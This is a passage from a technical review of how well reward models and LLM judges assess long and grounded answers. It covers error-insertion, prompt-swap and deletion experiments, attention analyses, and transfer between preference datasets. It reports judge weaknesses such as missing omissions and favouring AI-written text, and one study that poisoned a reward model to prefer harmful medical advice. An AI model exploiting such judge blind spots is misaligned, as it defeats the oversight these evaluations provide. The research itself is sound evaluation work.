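In June 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of models including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. The texts averaged more than 9,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical report in Liu and colleagues' set. Qwen3-Max had the best average, 67.4%, when given a reference answer to compare against. Without a reference or rubric, no model averaged more than 61%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 46%. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 does worse than guessing, because the models scored each research report separately, and a tie counted as an error unless the experts had also tied. Refusals and inputs that were too long also counted as errors. On a sample from WritingPreferenceBench, where the models compared texts directly,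 they scored between 51% and 64%, about the same as the models from 2025.

The four strongest judges were less accurate on longer texts when assessing the newer research reports, assessing the surveys and checking worked answers, but not when assessing creative writing. In one case, Qwen3-Max misjudged relevance. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered the software at length but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human experts gave it 5.87.

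More recent judges also seem to prefer writing like their own. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write sections of real academic papers and then judge them against the published sections. They preferred the AI-written version in 63.5–84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The experiment assumes that the expert's version is better, which may not always be true, but a judge with no bias towards AI writing would be unlikely to reject it so often. After the researchers optimised the grading rubric on a training set of human-written sections, the judges preferred the human-written versions in new papers. The rubric may reward better scholarship, or it may only reward prose that looks human. Testing it on pairs of human-written sections of different quality would help to tell which.

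## Experiments that alter the text being judged

Researchers can test what a reward model responds to by copying an answer, changing one thing in the copy and scoring both versions. Any difference in score must then come from the edit. Two answers in a benchmark usually differ in many ways. The better one may be longer, come from a stronger model and contain fewer mistakes, and a reward model that prefers it could be responding to any of these. This makes it hard to explain why the two main long-form benchmarks disagree.

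Edits usually change more than intended. *RATE* (2024) estimates how attributes such as sentiment affect rewards by having a language model rewrite each answer with the attribute changed. The rewriting may also alter the grammar or tone, and the reward model may respond to that instead. It helps to edit both copies of an answer in the same way, so that they differ only in the attribute being tested.

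### An error in a known place

Huang and colleagues did this in an experiment separate from their benchmark rankings, which they call a needle-in-a-haystack test. It had four steps:

1. They picked 100 instructions at random from Long-form RewardBench, leaving out maths because an inserted error would disrupt the rest of a solution.
2. Gemini 2.5 answered each instruction at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.
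3. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of each answer, and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same place in the other. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful ones came from a set of prepared phrases.
4. They spread the insertions evenly through the text, with one for every 1,000 tokens.

The experiment produced 7,200 pairs, which equals 100 instructions × (1 + 2 + … + 8) insertion points × 2 kinds of fault. Each pair therefore probably contains a single error, and an 8,000-token answer supplies eight pairs for each kind of fault, each with the error in a different place. The paper's wording would also allow several errors in one long answer. This affects what the test measures, because a single error makes up a smaller share of a longer answer, whereas one error per 1,000 tokens makes up about the same share at any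 length.

GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern when language models search long inputs for information. Length affected the accuracy of the other model, Skywork's older 8B classifier, much less, but it was better at detecting errors near the end than earlier ones.

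Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned this from its training data. The two texts in a preference pair share a prompt and differ only after it, so training could teach a model to concentrate on the later part of its input. This would explain why a classifier gives more weight to the answer than to the prompt. It explains less well why the end of an answer matters more than its beginning, since two answers usually differ from the first sentence. Another possible cause is that the state at the last token determines the score, so information about an early error has to persist through thousands of later tokens that are identical in both copies.

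The experiment included only two models, so it can't show that classifiers and LLM judges differ in general, though the same team found a similar contrast when they varied the length of the training data. If each pair contains one error, there are only about 100 pairs for each combination of length, position and fault. At 80% accuracy, that gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the broad trends are more reliable than the result for any one combination. Still, most reports in DeepResearch RewardBench have between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the classifier's accuracy held steady up to 8,000. This is some evidence that length alone doesn't explain why classifiers lag on research reports.

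### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

A judge with enough general knowledge can spot many inserted falsehoods without looking at a source. Researchers can test whether a reward model uses the text it has been given by keeping the answer fixed and changing the prompt. For example, they could add the repair cost to the ferry notice in the first section.

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B classifier on the HH-RLHF chat data. In one conversation, a user wants tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and the answer recommends preparing meals in advance and eating a variety of whole foods. The classifier gave this answer a score of 3.06. They then rewrote the conversation by hand so that the user asks how to reduce their environmental impact. The same answer no longer addressed the question, but it still scored 2.91.

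A Bradley-Terry model's scores can't be compared across prompts, so this result is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The model could have a higher baseline for the new conversation, where a good answer might score 5. In the second example, the user asks for laptops for everyday office work and the answer recommends three gaming machines. When the researchers changed the last message to ask for just "a few more laptops", the score rose from 1.52 to 2.36, although the user had said earlier that they needed the laptop for work and browsing. The model may have responded to the last message but given too little weight to the earlier one.

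A larger test avoids the problem of shifting baselines. It uses RPR, a dataset in which the same two answers appear under two scenarios, and the preferred answer under one is the worse answer under the other. Dou and colleagues found that their classifier kept the same preference in 81% of cases. A model that never changed its preference would be right half the time, because it would get one scenario right and the other wrong. Correctly changing it in the other 19% of cases raises accuracy only to

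0.81 × 50% + 0.19 × 100% = 59.5%.

This is good evidence that the classifier mostly ignored the scenario, but it comes from one model trained on chat, and the test concerns scenarios rather than long documents.

### Removing the prompt

Dou and colleagues also deleted more and more of the conversation, starting from its beginning, and measured the classifier's accuracy on ordinary HH-RLHF pairs. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it missing, 68.5% with 90% missing and 61.8% with 97% missing.

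Accuracy may have dropped only slightly at 90% because the text that remained often included what the classifier needed. The last tenth of an average HH-RLHF prompt is about 80 characters, enough for a short question. When GPT-4o marked which parts of the longer conversations were relevant to judging the answers, they tended to be near the end. The result at 97% is harder to explain this way. An average prompt would have only about 24 characters left, but the classifier kept more than half of its advantage over guessing (11.8 points out of 22). It must have got most of the remaining advantage from the answers alone.

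Deletion tests can also understate how much a reward model relies on the deleted text. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested models that estimate whether a maths solution is correct. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the models' scores much more than deleting the question did, especially on school-level problems. The deletion results alone would suggest that the question hardly matters, since choosing the best of 16 solutions gave an average accuracy of 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when no reward model was used.

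So the reward models compared the solution with the question when they were given the question. They could probably still do well without it because a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers. Deleting the source of a grounded summary shows how well a reward model can guess the summary's quality from the summary alone. Altering the source better tests whether the model compares the two.

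*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescored short chat answers under the wrong prompts, and one of Skywork's newer classifiers scored them far lower than under the original prompts. Some reward models therefore take the prompt into account. But a model could notice an obvious mismatch, such as an answer about laptops under a question about gardening, without being able to tell that a summary gives the wrong date.

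*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a more demanding test for LLM judges. A language model picks one value that appears in both the answer and the supplied passages, such as a date, and rewrites every passage that states or implies it. A faithful answer to the new passages must then differ from the original. Scoring both answers against both versions of the passages would also avoid the baseline problem, since a reward model that uses the passages should reverse its preference when they change.

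### What attention can prove

Dou and colleagues measured their classifier's attention to see why it neglected the conversation. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, each token's internal state draws on earlier tokens in proportion to attention weights that add up to 1. Averaged over all the layer groups in their results, about 75% of the last token's attention went to two special tokens that mark the start of the text and the end of the conversation. About 15% went to the conversation itself and about 10% to the answer.

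Dou and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the answer. Their figures only partly support this, because the conversation as a whole received more attention than the answer in five of the seven groups of layers. But the conversation is also longer, and at HH-RLHF's average lengths the answer would receive about 1.8 times as much attention per character.

Attention maps can suggest which passages affect a model's score, but researchers still have to change a passage and see whether the score changes. A passage that gets little attention from the last token can still affect the score, because its information can reach that token indirectly. The marker at the end of the conversation comes after all of the messages, so its state may already contain a summary of them, and the tokens in the answer can draw on the conversation too. A passage that gets a lot of attention may have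 little effect on the score if later calculations make little use of the information taken from it.

The same caution applies to their finding that the classifier gave more attention to the conversation when it judged correctly. The pairs it got right may have been easier. The published weights within the conversation also add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect judgments, so they show how the classifier divided its attention among parts of the conversation, but not whether the total was higher when it judged correctly.

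Their proposed remedy, AttnRM, provides better evidence because it changes the attention directly. A language model first splits each long conversation into ten equal segments and marks those relevant to judging the answers. The classifier then learns from a loss with two extra terms:

loss = ordinary preference loss − β × (average attention to relevant segments) + γ × (unevenness of that attention).

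The second extra term discourages the model from putting all its attention on a few tokens. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, average accuracy on four out-of-domain test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. The gain is modest, and averaging the weights of several reward models raised accuracy to 60.1% without any attention term. When β was too large, the classifier's scores depended too little on the quality of the answer, and policies trained on those scores did worse than policies trained with the standard model.

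The largest gain came on summaries of Reddit posts, where one would expect attention to the source to help most. GPT-4o preferred summaries from a policy trained with AttnRM 62% of the time and those from a policy trained with a standard reward model 29% of the time. This doesn't show that the summaries became more accurate, because GPT-4o's published instructions were to assess the summaries' potential harm and didn't mention faithfulness or coverage.

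### Links and the order of reports

Some edits shouldn't change the verdict at all. Liu and colleagues made two changes of this kind to the research reports in DeepResearch RewardBench.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues compared results with and without the web addresses. The LLM judges' accuracy barely changed, and the classifiers did slightly better with the links left in. Liu and colleagues think this is because links are so common in the models' training data. The result suggests that long lists of addresses don't confuse reward models. But the researchers removed the links from every report in a group, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge would penalise a report for being the only one without sources. Removing them from just one report would test that.

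The second change was to the order in which LLM judges read the reports, which shifted accuracy by up to 7 points. The share of verdicts that changed may be larger, because newly correct verdicts on some groups can offset newly wrong ones on others. Order doesn't affect sequence classifiers. For an LLM judge, a developer can run each comparison in several orders and average the results, but this multiplies the compute needed to read long reports.

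### Deleting content

The tests above provide little evidence about comprehensiveness. To test whether a judge notices an omission, researchers can delete a fact from a good answer and see whether the score falls. Several 2026 studies do this, all with prompted LLM judges.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these experiments in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which studied notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs, each with a verified note and a copy containing one fault. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They ran eight versions of an LLM judge, varying whether it checked completeness, whether it gave a score or a yes/no verdict, and how many times it ran.

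With ties counted as half right, the eight judges scored between 79% and 94% on added or altered facts but only between 50% and 63% on omissions. Asking a yes/no judge to check for missing information made it flag 40% of the notes with omissions, up from 10%, but also 32% of the complete notes, up from 9%, so the instruction mostly made it more likely to flag any note. These judges answered without extended reasoning, but two designs showed the same gap between omissions and other errors when rerun with a Gemini-family judge that did reason.

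One explanation is that a deleted sentence leaves no tokens for a transformer to attend to. This comes from AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models saw a document before and after editing and were much worse at finding deletions than insertions. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. Their best single prompt of this kind still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions, while flagging 6% of the complete ones. One of the ordinary judges, which Fox's company Composo uses in production, also did badly on omissions (52%).

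People may not have the same weakness. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

Removing a fact completely is also difficult, because real notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed verification, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The best of the eight judges scored 69% when the fact was completely gone, but 53% when the note still stated it elsewhere. Long reports often give their main findings in both a summary and the body, so a judge would probably struggle to notice if a finding were missing from one of them. In some cases the omission may not matter much to the reader.

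*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make one small edit to each of 200 research reports. The edits included removing evidence, leaving part of the question uncovered, adding factual errors and making the writing worse. The best of 14 judges, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the original above the edited version only 47.5% of the time, with ties counted as failures. Judging individual passages instead of the whole report raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9% and GPT-5.4 from 38.0% to 55.3%. It helped with missing evidence and incomplete coverage, but judging the whole report was better for detecting when the report had drifted off topic.

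*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar result on a simpler task. Qwen2.5 7B reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with two wrong entries added and some with two correct entries missing. It caught 71% of the wrong entries and restored 10% of the missing ones. The 71% overstates the model's ability to spot errors, because it also proposed removing about two entries from each correct list.

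The wording of the task also matters. Judges in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) accepted 78–99% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. The judges had been asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can often work out a missing step from the rest. But if a summary leaves out that a ferry has no weekend service, a reader who hasn't seen the source can't work that out.

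No one seems to have published a test that deletes content from long answers and scores both versions with a sequence classifier. Ren and colleagues' writing test, on which two Skywork classifiers did well, comes closest. Some of its answers were written for a request with fewer requirements, so they are likely to lack something the full request called for. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote each answer from scratch, so the answers differed in other ways too.

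Fox and colleagues have released their pairs, which would be a good starting point for testing classifiers. The test would need to control for length, because deleting a fact also shortens the text, and a classifier that simply scores longer answers higher would appear to detect every omission. Researchers could delete an unimportant passage of the same length from another copy. A classifier that rewards comprehensiveness should score that copy higher than the one missing the important fact.

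## Transfer experiments between preference datasets

In transfer experiments, researchers train otherwise identical reward models on different preference datasets, then test each one on datasets it hasn't seen. This isolates the effect of the training data, whereas differences in benchmark scores between existing reward models could also come from their size or design. Nearly all of these experiments use short texts, but they show how much accuracy a reward model loses when moved from one chat dataset to another. That loss can serve as a baseline for the move to long or grounded answers.

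### Six datasets, small teachers and larger students

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. The table gives average lengths in tokens and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer.

| Dataset | Category | Prompt | Chosen answer | Chosen is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (from HH-RLHF) | helpful | 162 | 56 | 59% |
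| HelpSteer3 | helpful | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | helpful | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless (from HH-RLHF) | harmless | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | harmless | 137 | 47 | 34% |

Their main interest was weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels the data for a stronger one. It stands in for people supervising AI systems whose work they can't fully check, such as someone comparing two research reports on an unfamiliar subject. For each dataset, they followed these steps:

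1. Split the training pairs in half.
2. Train a small teacher, Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 1.7B, on the original labels of one half.
3. Have the teacher label the other half, with a probability for each pair instead of a verdict.
4. Train an 8B student from the same model family on the teacher's labels.
5. Train another 8B model on the original labels for comparison.

Le and colleagues then tested every model on its own dataset and on the other two in its category, without training it on those two. All the reward models are sequence classifiers. The original labels, which the paper calls "gold", are correct only by each dataset's own standard, which for UltraFeedback means GPT-4's ratings.

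An older measure of weak-to-strong training divides the student's gain over its teacher by the gain of a student trained on the original labels. This breaks down when the teacher is already good. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen model trained on original labels beat the teacher by only 0.08 points, so a student that beat it by 2.21 points had "recovered" about 2,700% of the gap. Le and colleagues therefore also report three plain differences in accuracy:

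- source gain = student − teacher, on the dataset they were trained on
- transfer gain = student − teacher, on another dataset
- net transfer = transfer gain − any amount by which the student falls below the teacher on the original dataset

Net transfer penalises a student that improves on other datasets by losing accuracy on the one it was trained on. For example, one Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points behind it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was −5.72. All three measures compare a student with its own teacher. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by training on a different dataset requires comparing the student with a model trained on the dataset being tested.

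### Correct labels also transfer poorly

For that comparison, this table gives the accuracy (%) of the 8B models trained on original labels, averaged over Llama and Qwen. The training dataset is on the left.

| Trained on | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.0 | 66.6 | 73.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 59.7 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.8 | 70.5 | 77.4 |

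A model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 12 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than a model trained on Anthropic Helpful, although both datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness and neither model learned from a weak teacher. The HelpSteer3 model beats guessing by 9.7 points, compared with 22 for the Anthropic Helpful model. The average loss across all helpfulness transfers is 8.4 points.

The harmlessness results are less consistent.

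| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.7 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| RAIL | 69.9 | 95.9 | 91.5 |

The average transfer loss on harmlessness is 2.0 points, or 5.9 points without PKU-SafeRLHF as a target. The lower figure is misleading because models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did worse on its test set than models trained on either of the other datasets, so transfer to it counts as a gain of four to seven points. Perhaps its training labels are noisier than its test labels.

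Le and colleagues use these models to divide a student's total loss into two parts:

total loss = loss from training on another dataset's original labels + further loss from replacing those labels with a teacher's.

The averages below, in percentage points, cover all 24 combinations of training set, test set and model family.

| How the student was trained | Total loss | From the dataset | From weak labels |
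|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels only | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| With a bonus for confident predictions | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM, where the strong model writes reasons and the weak one picks the label | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' own method | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

For a student that simply learns from its teacher's labels, the mismatch between datasets accounts for about 82% of the accuracy lost in transfer, so better labels for the same source data would recover very little of it. *MASPRM* (2025) gives a roughly comparable figure from a different setting. It used reward models to guide a search for answers to maths and knowledge questions, and scores fell by 5.8 points on average when a model moved to a related dataset.

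But the weak labels in this experiment were unlikely to do much harm. On their own datasets, the teachers were on average only 2.2 points less accurate than the 8B models trained on original labels. A person judging a long report outside their field might fall much further short of an expert. The teachers also labelled the same kind of data they had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the teacher labels unfamiliar data. In an experiment with image classifiers, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. The paper's preference experiments include teachers trained on helpfulness that label harmlessness data. Someone who labels long reports after practising on chat replies is in a similar position, so weak labels may do more harm there than Le and colleagues found.

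### Which differences between datasets matter

Le and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment which difference between the datasets causes the loss, because prompts, answers, annotators and criteria all change together. Their tables make two explanations less likely. A learned preference for long or short answers probably isn't the main cause, since the chosen answer is longer about equally often in all three helpfulness datasets. The loss also doesn't simply grow with the difference in length. UltraFeedback's chosen answers are about five times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, yet models trained on Anthropic Helpful lost only 4.0 points on UltraFeedback. Models trained on UltraFeedback lost 8.8 points on HelpSteer3, whose answers are much closer in length to UltraFeedback's.

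*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that unfamiliar answers reduced a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested LLaMA reward models on 69 distribution shifts and found that they did very well even on extreme ones, partly because they preferred text that a language model can easily predict, and good answers often have this property. The same models often failed when the prompt offered "$100" for an incorrect answer. Good transfer can therefore come from a shortcut that happens to work on both datasets. Predictability would be a poor shortcut for grounded answers, since a plausible invention can be easier to predict than an unusual fact from the source.

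### Staying close to the pretrained model

ANCHOR, short for Representation Anchoring, rests on the idea that a pretrained language model already contains features useful for judging answers, and that training on one narrow dataset distorts them. Le and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalise the student when its hidden states (the vectors it computes for each token) move away from the copy's. If h is the student's vector for a token in the final layer, h₀ is the frozen model's vector for the same token, and d is the number of values in each, the distance for one answer is

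D = average over the answer's tokens of ‖h − h₀‖² / d.

The full loss for a pair of answers, a and b, is

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + λ(D(a) + D(b)).

Here q is the teacher's probability that answer a is better and p is the student's. The first two terms train the student to match its teacher, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. Le and colleagues tried λ = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the weakest setting worked best. This adds about 14% to the training time but no extra computation when the reward model is used afterwards.

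The benefit of anchoring averages 0.9 points and varies a lot. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. In the opposite direction, it lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 68.9% to 66.3%. Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its 1.7B teacher's 59.4%. The 8B Qwen model trained on original labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.4%, so anchoring can't be the only reason for the shortfall.

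Smaller differences are hard to interpret. HelpSteer3's test set has 915 pairs, which gives a margin of error of nearly three points. The reported variation between training runs doesn't help much, because about 40% of the published standard deviations are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, and none is above 0.77.

Other ways of limiting change gave part of the same benefit. In the Llama experiment on HelpSteer3, one alternative penalised changes to the model's weights instead of its hidden states. Its transfer gain was 9.0 points on UltraFeedback, against 7.9 for anchoring, but only 4.2 on Anthropic Helpful, against 8.2. Stopping training early also helped less than anchoring overall. Le and colleagues then used the Llama reward models to choose the best of four UltraFeedback answers. The model trained on HelpSteer3 was right 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without it, while an anchored model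 trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 55.5%.

Anchoring mostly reduces the loss from weak labels, which was the smaller of the two losses. The models trained on original labels had no anchor, so the comparison doesn't show whether anchoring would also reduce the 5.22 points lost to the change of dataset. Training an anchored model on the original labels would test this.

The idea has a longer history. A new reward model starts with a randomly initialised output layer, and training that layer can disturb the useful features beneath it. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the model's original text-generating layer and training it alongside the new one:

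loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss.

Both layers read the same hidden states, so the model must keep the information it needs to write text. In the most stable version, the text-generation loss trains the model to assign a high probability to the chosen answer. The table shows accuracy (%) for a 2B model trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data.

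| Training method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new layer trained | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Average or minimum of three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The gain was largest on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing the pretrained features completely gave the worst results, so the model needs to change, but only to a limited extent. The regularised model's performance also fell less than the ordinary model's when the training set shrank to 40,000 pairs.

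Later results are less encouraging. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested the technique with different weights on the text-generation loss. The technique scored between about 45 and 65, always below ordinary training. An 8B classifier that uses it also came seventh out of eight on OpenGenAlign's grounded answers, though its competitors had different training data. Regularisation may help a model trained on a small or narrow dataset, but there is little evidence that it can replace data from the new task.

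### Preference tuning when the domain changes

A policy can also learn directly from preferences, so researchers can measure transfer in the answers it writes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on a source domain and tested them on a target domain in three settings:

- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles
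- from questions about engineering to questions about cooking
- from requests involving cybercrime to requests involving violence and physical harm

The experiments compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, with five preference methods. Two of these, PPO and GRPO, use reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The other three, DPO, KTO and ORPO, learn from a fixed set of labelled answers without a separate reward model.

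GPT-5-nano compared each policy's summaries and answers to questions with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of summaries from Llama-based policies that it preferred to the human versions. "AI-labelled" means that a larger model wrote the chosen answers and the dataset's human answers were used as the rejected ones. The SFT policy in the last row was trained only on the larger model's answers.

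| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| PPO on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| DPO on AI-labelled Reddit posts | 90.5 | 62.9 | 27.6 |
| DPO on AI-labelled news | 95.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| SFT on AI-written news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 | 12.3 |

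On news articles, the three preference methods trained on Reddit data score within two points of one another. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps between Reddit and news scores that DPO and similar methods specialise too much in the source domain, while GRPO avoids this. But DPO's gap is large because it did much better on Reddit posts, and the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points. Developers who care about news summaries would have little reason to prefer GRPO on this evidence. It does outperform PPO on Reddit posts, but that result doesn't concern transfer.

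Data from the target domain made much more difference than the choice of method. Moving from human-labelled to AI-labelled Reddit data raised DPO's score on news by 4.8 points, and switching the AI-labelled data from Reddit to news added another 15.6. So most of the benefit came from the data's subject matter and format, not the larger model's better writing. With only a tenth of the AI-labelled news data, DPO scored 77.1%, compared with 78.5% using all of it. *GRAM* (2025) similarly found that 3,000 summarisation pairs adapted a general reward model about as well as 92,000.

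The policies trained on AI-labelled data scored highly, but their summaries of news articles were very similar to one another. About 10% began "The article discusses" and went on to say what the author argues and recommends, compared with 0.2% of the human summaries. The training pairs had also pushed these policies towards the larger model's style and away from that of the human references, and GPT-5-nano then compared their summaries with references of the same kind. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a style the judge favours. The win rates don't show whether the summaries left out fewer facts or invented fewer details.

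Policies trained on engineering answers seemed to lose almost no performance on cooking questions, but their answers often treated cooking as an engineering problem, and the judge had no instruction to penalise this. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the policies trained only on engineering data lost three to four points, while the DPO policy trained on AI-labelled cooking data gained 3.5. A general judge can make transfer look better than it is because it applies a similar standard in both domains.

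The safety results are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs, the policy gave safe answers to only 43.9% of cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of prompts about violence. It had barely learned safety in the source domain, so there was little to transfer. One possible reason is that the labels record which of two answers is safer, and both may be unsafe. Using AI-labelled data on violence for both fine-tuning and the reward model raised the scores to 99.8% and 95.6%. But fine-tuning OLMo on such data without preference training gave almost identical scores, so the reward model may have contributed little.

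### When the prompt determines the preferred style

Preferences can also differ between users. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to these differences without further training. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers to the same question, written in clearly different styles that vary in formality, concision, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a prompt that makes that answer the most suitable of the four. In one item, the question is what armed robbery is. A terse legal definition suits a user preparing court documents, and a casual, detailed explanation suits one running a workshop for teenagers.

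To keep correctness fixed, Zhou and Li checked the maths answers against known solutions and ran the code against tests. In the other categories, language models judged whether the answers were good and consistent with one another, and people inspected a fifth of the items.

Every answer is the best one under its own prompt, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would score 50% on pairs and 25% on best of four. The best of the 24 model configurations on pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 70.0% and 49.2%. To see what this means, let c be the share of answer pairs on which a model correctly changes its preference with the prompt, and w the share on which it picks the wrong answer both times. Then

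accuracy = 50% + (c − w) / 2.

An accuracy of 70% means c − w is 40%, so the model changed its preference correctly on at least 40% of the pairs and kept the same preference on at most 60%. The chat classifier that Dou and colleagues tested kept the same preference 81% of the time when the scenario changed. The datasets differ, but some newer classifiers probably respond to the prompt more than that one did.

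Qwen3-235B did about as well as the Skywork classifier when it ranked all four answers together, scoring 69.8% on pairs and 49.3% on best of four. But when Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of each prompt, Qwen gave the same full ranking for all three versions only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the classifier. Large changes in ranking after a prompt is reworded add noise to a training signal, although consistency alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

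### From short texts to long ones

Only a few of these results involve long answers. The Skywork classifier scored 67.7% on RMGAP's creative and other writing, which averages 1,454 tokens, compared with 65.9% on much shorter reasoning answers and 73.1% on chat. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by dividing training data into four groups by answer length, training classifiers and generative models on each group, and testing them all on Long-form RewardBench. The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to improve with longer training texts. So a classifier doesn't necessarily need long examples to judge long answers, at least when its training data otherwise suits the test.

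None of these experiments tests whether a reward model trained on chat can detect an unsupported claim or an omission in a long report, but they help to interpret tests that come closer to doing so. On OpenGenAlign, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own kind of data beat the best existing model by 7.8 points. Le and colleagues' helpfulness models lost 8.4 points on average when moved from one chat dataset to another. That 7.8-point lead is therefore no larger than one would expect from matching the training data to the test, and it isn't by itself evidence that judging hallucination or comprehensiveness is especially hard to learn from chat.

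In Le and colleagues' experiments, no 8B model trained on original labels scored below 58% on an unfamiliar dataset. On the unanswerable questions in ContextualJudgeBench, however, the smaller Skywork classifier chose the correct refusal only 8% of the time. Its preference for answering over refusing seems to have carried over intact to a task where refusing was correct.

A preference learned in one domain can transfer to others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a Llama 8B reward model on 1,000 pairs that taught it to favour harmful medical advice. The model then preferred the harmful answer in 97% of pairs about law, 95% about sport and 83% about finance, but only 55% about relationships. When a preference learned from chat data conflicts with what a document-grounded task requires, such transfer makes the reward model worse at that task.

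## Training experiments with long-form and grounded preference data

If reward models judge grounded answers badly because they learned from unsuitable preference data, training them on grounded preferences should help. The cleanest test compares two models that differ only in their training data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 50,000 general preference pairs and the other on the same pairs plus the 33,000 grounded pairs in OpenGenAlign.

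### Adding grounded pairs to general ones

Both models are sequence classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained for one epoch with the same settings. The general pairs are a random sample from Preference-700K, which covers chat, safety, maths and code. The grounded pairs are split equally between web answers, restaurant descriptions and news summaries. The table also includes a third model, trained on the grounded pairs alone, and the best existing model that Zhang and colleagues tested.

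| Training pairs | RewardBench | OpenGenAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 general | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| 50,000 general and 33,000 grounded | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| 33,000 grounded | not reported | 85.9 |
| Best existing model | 88.8 | 78.1 |

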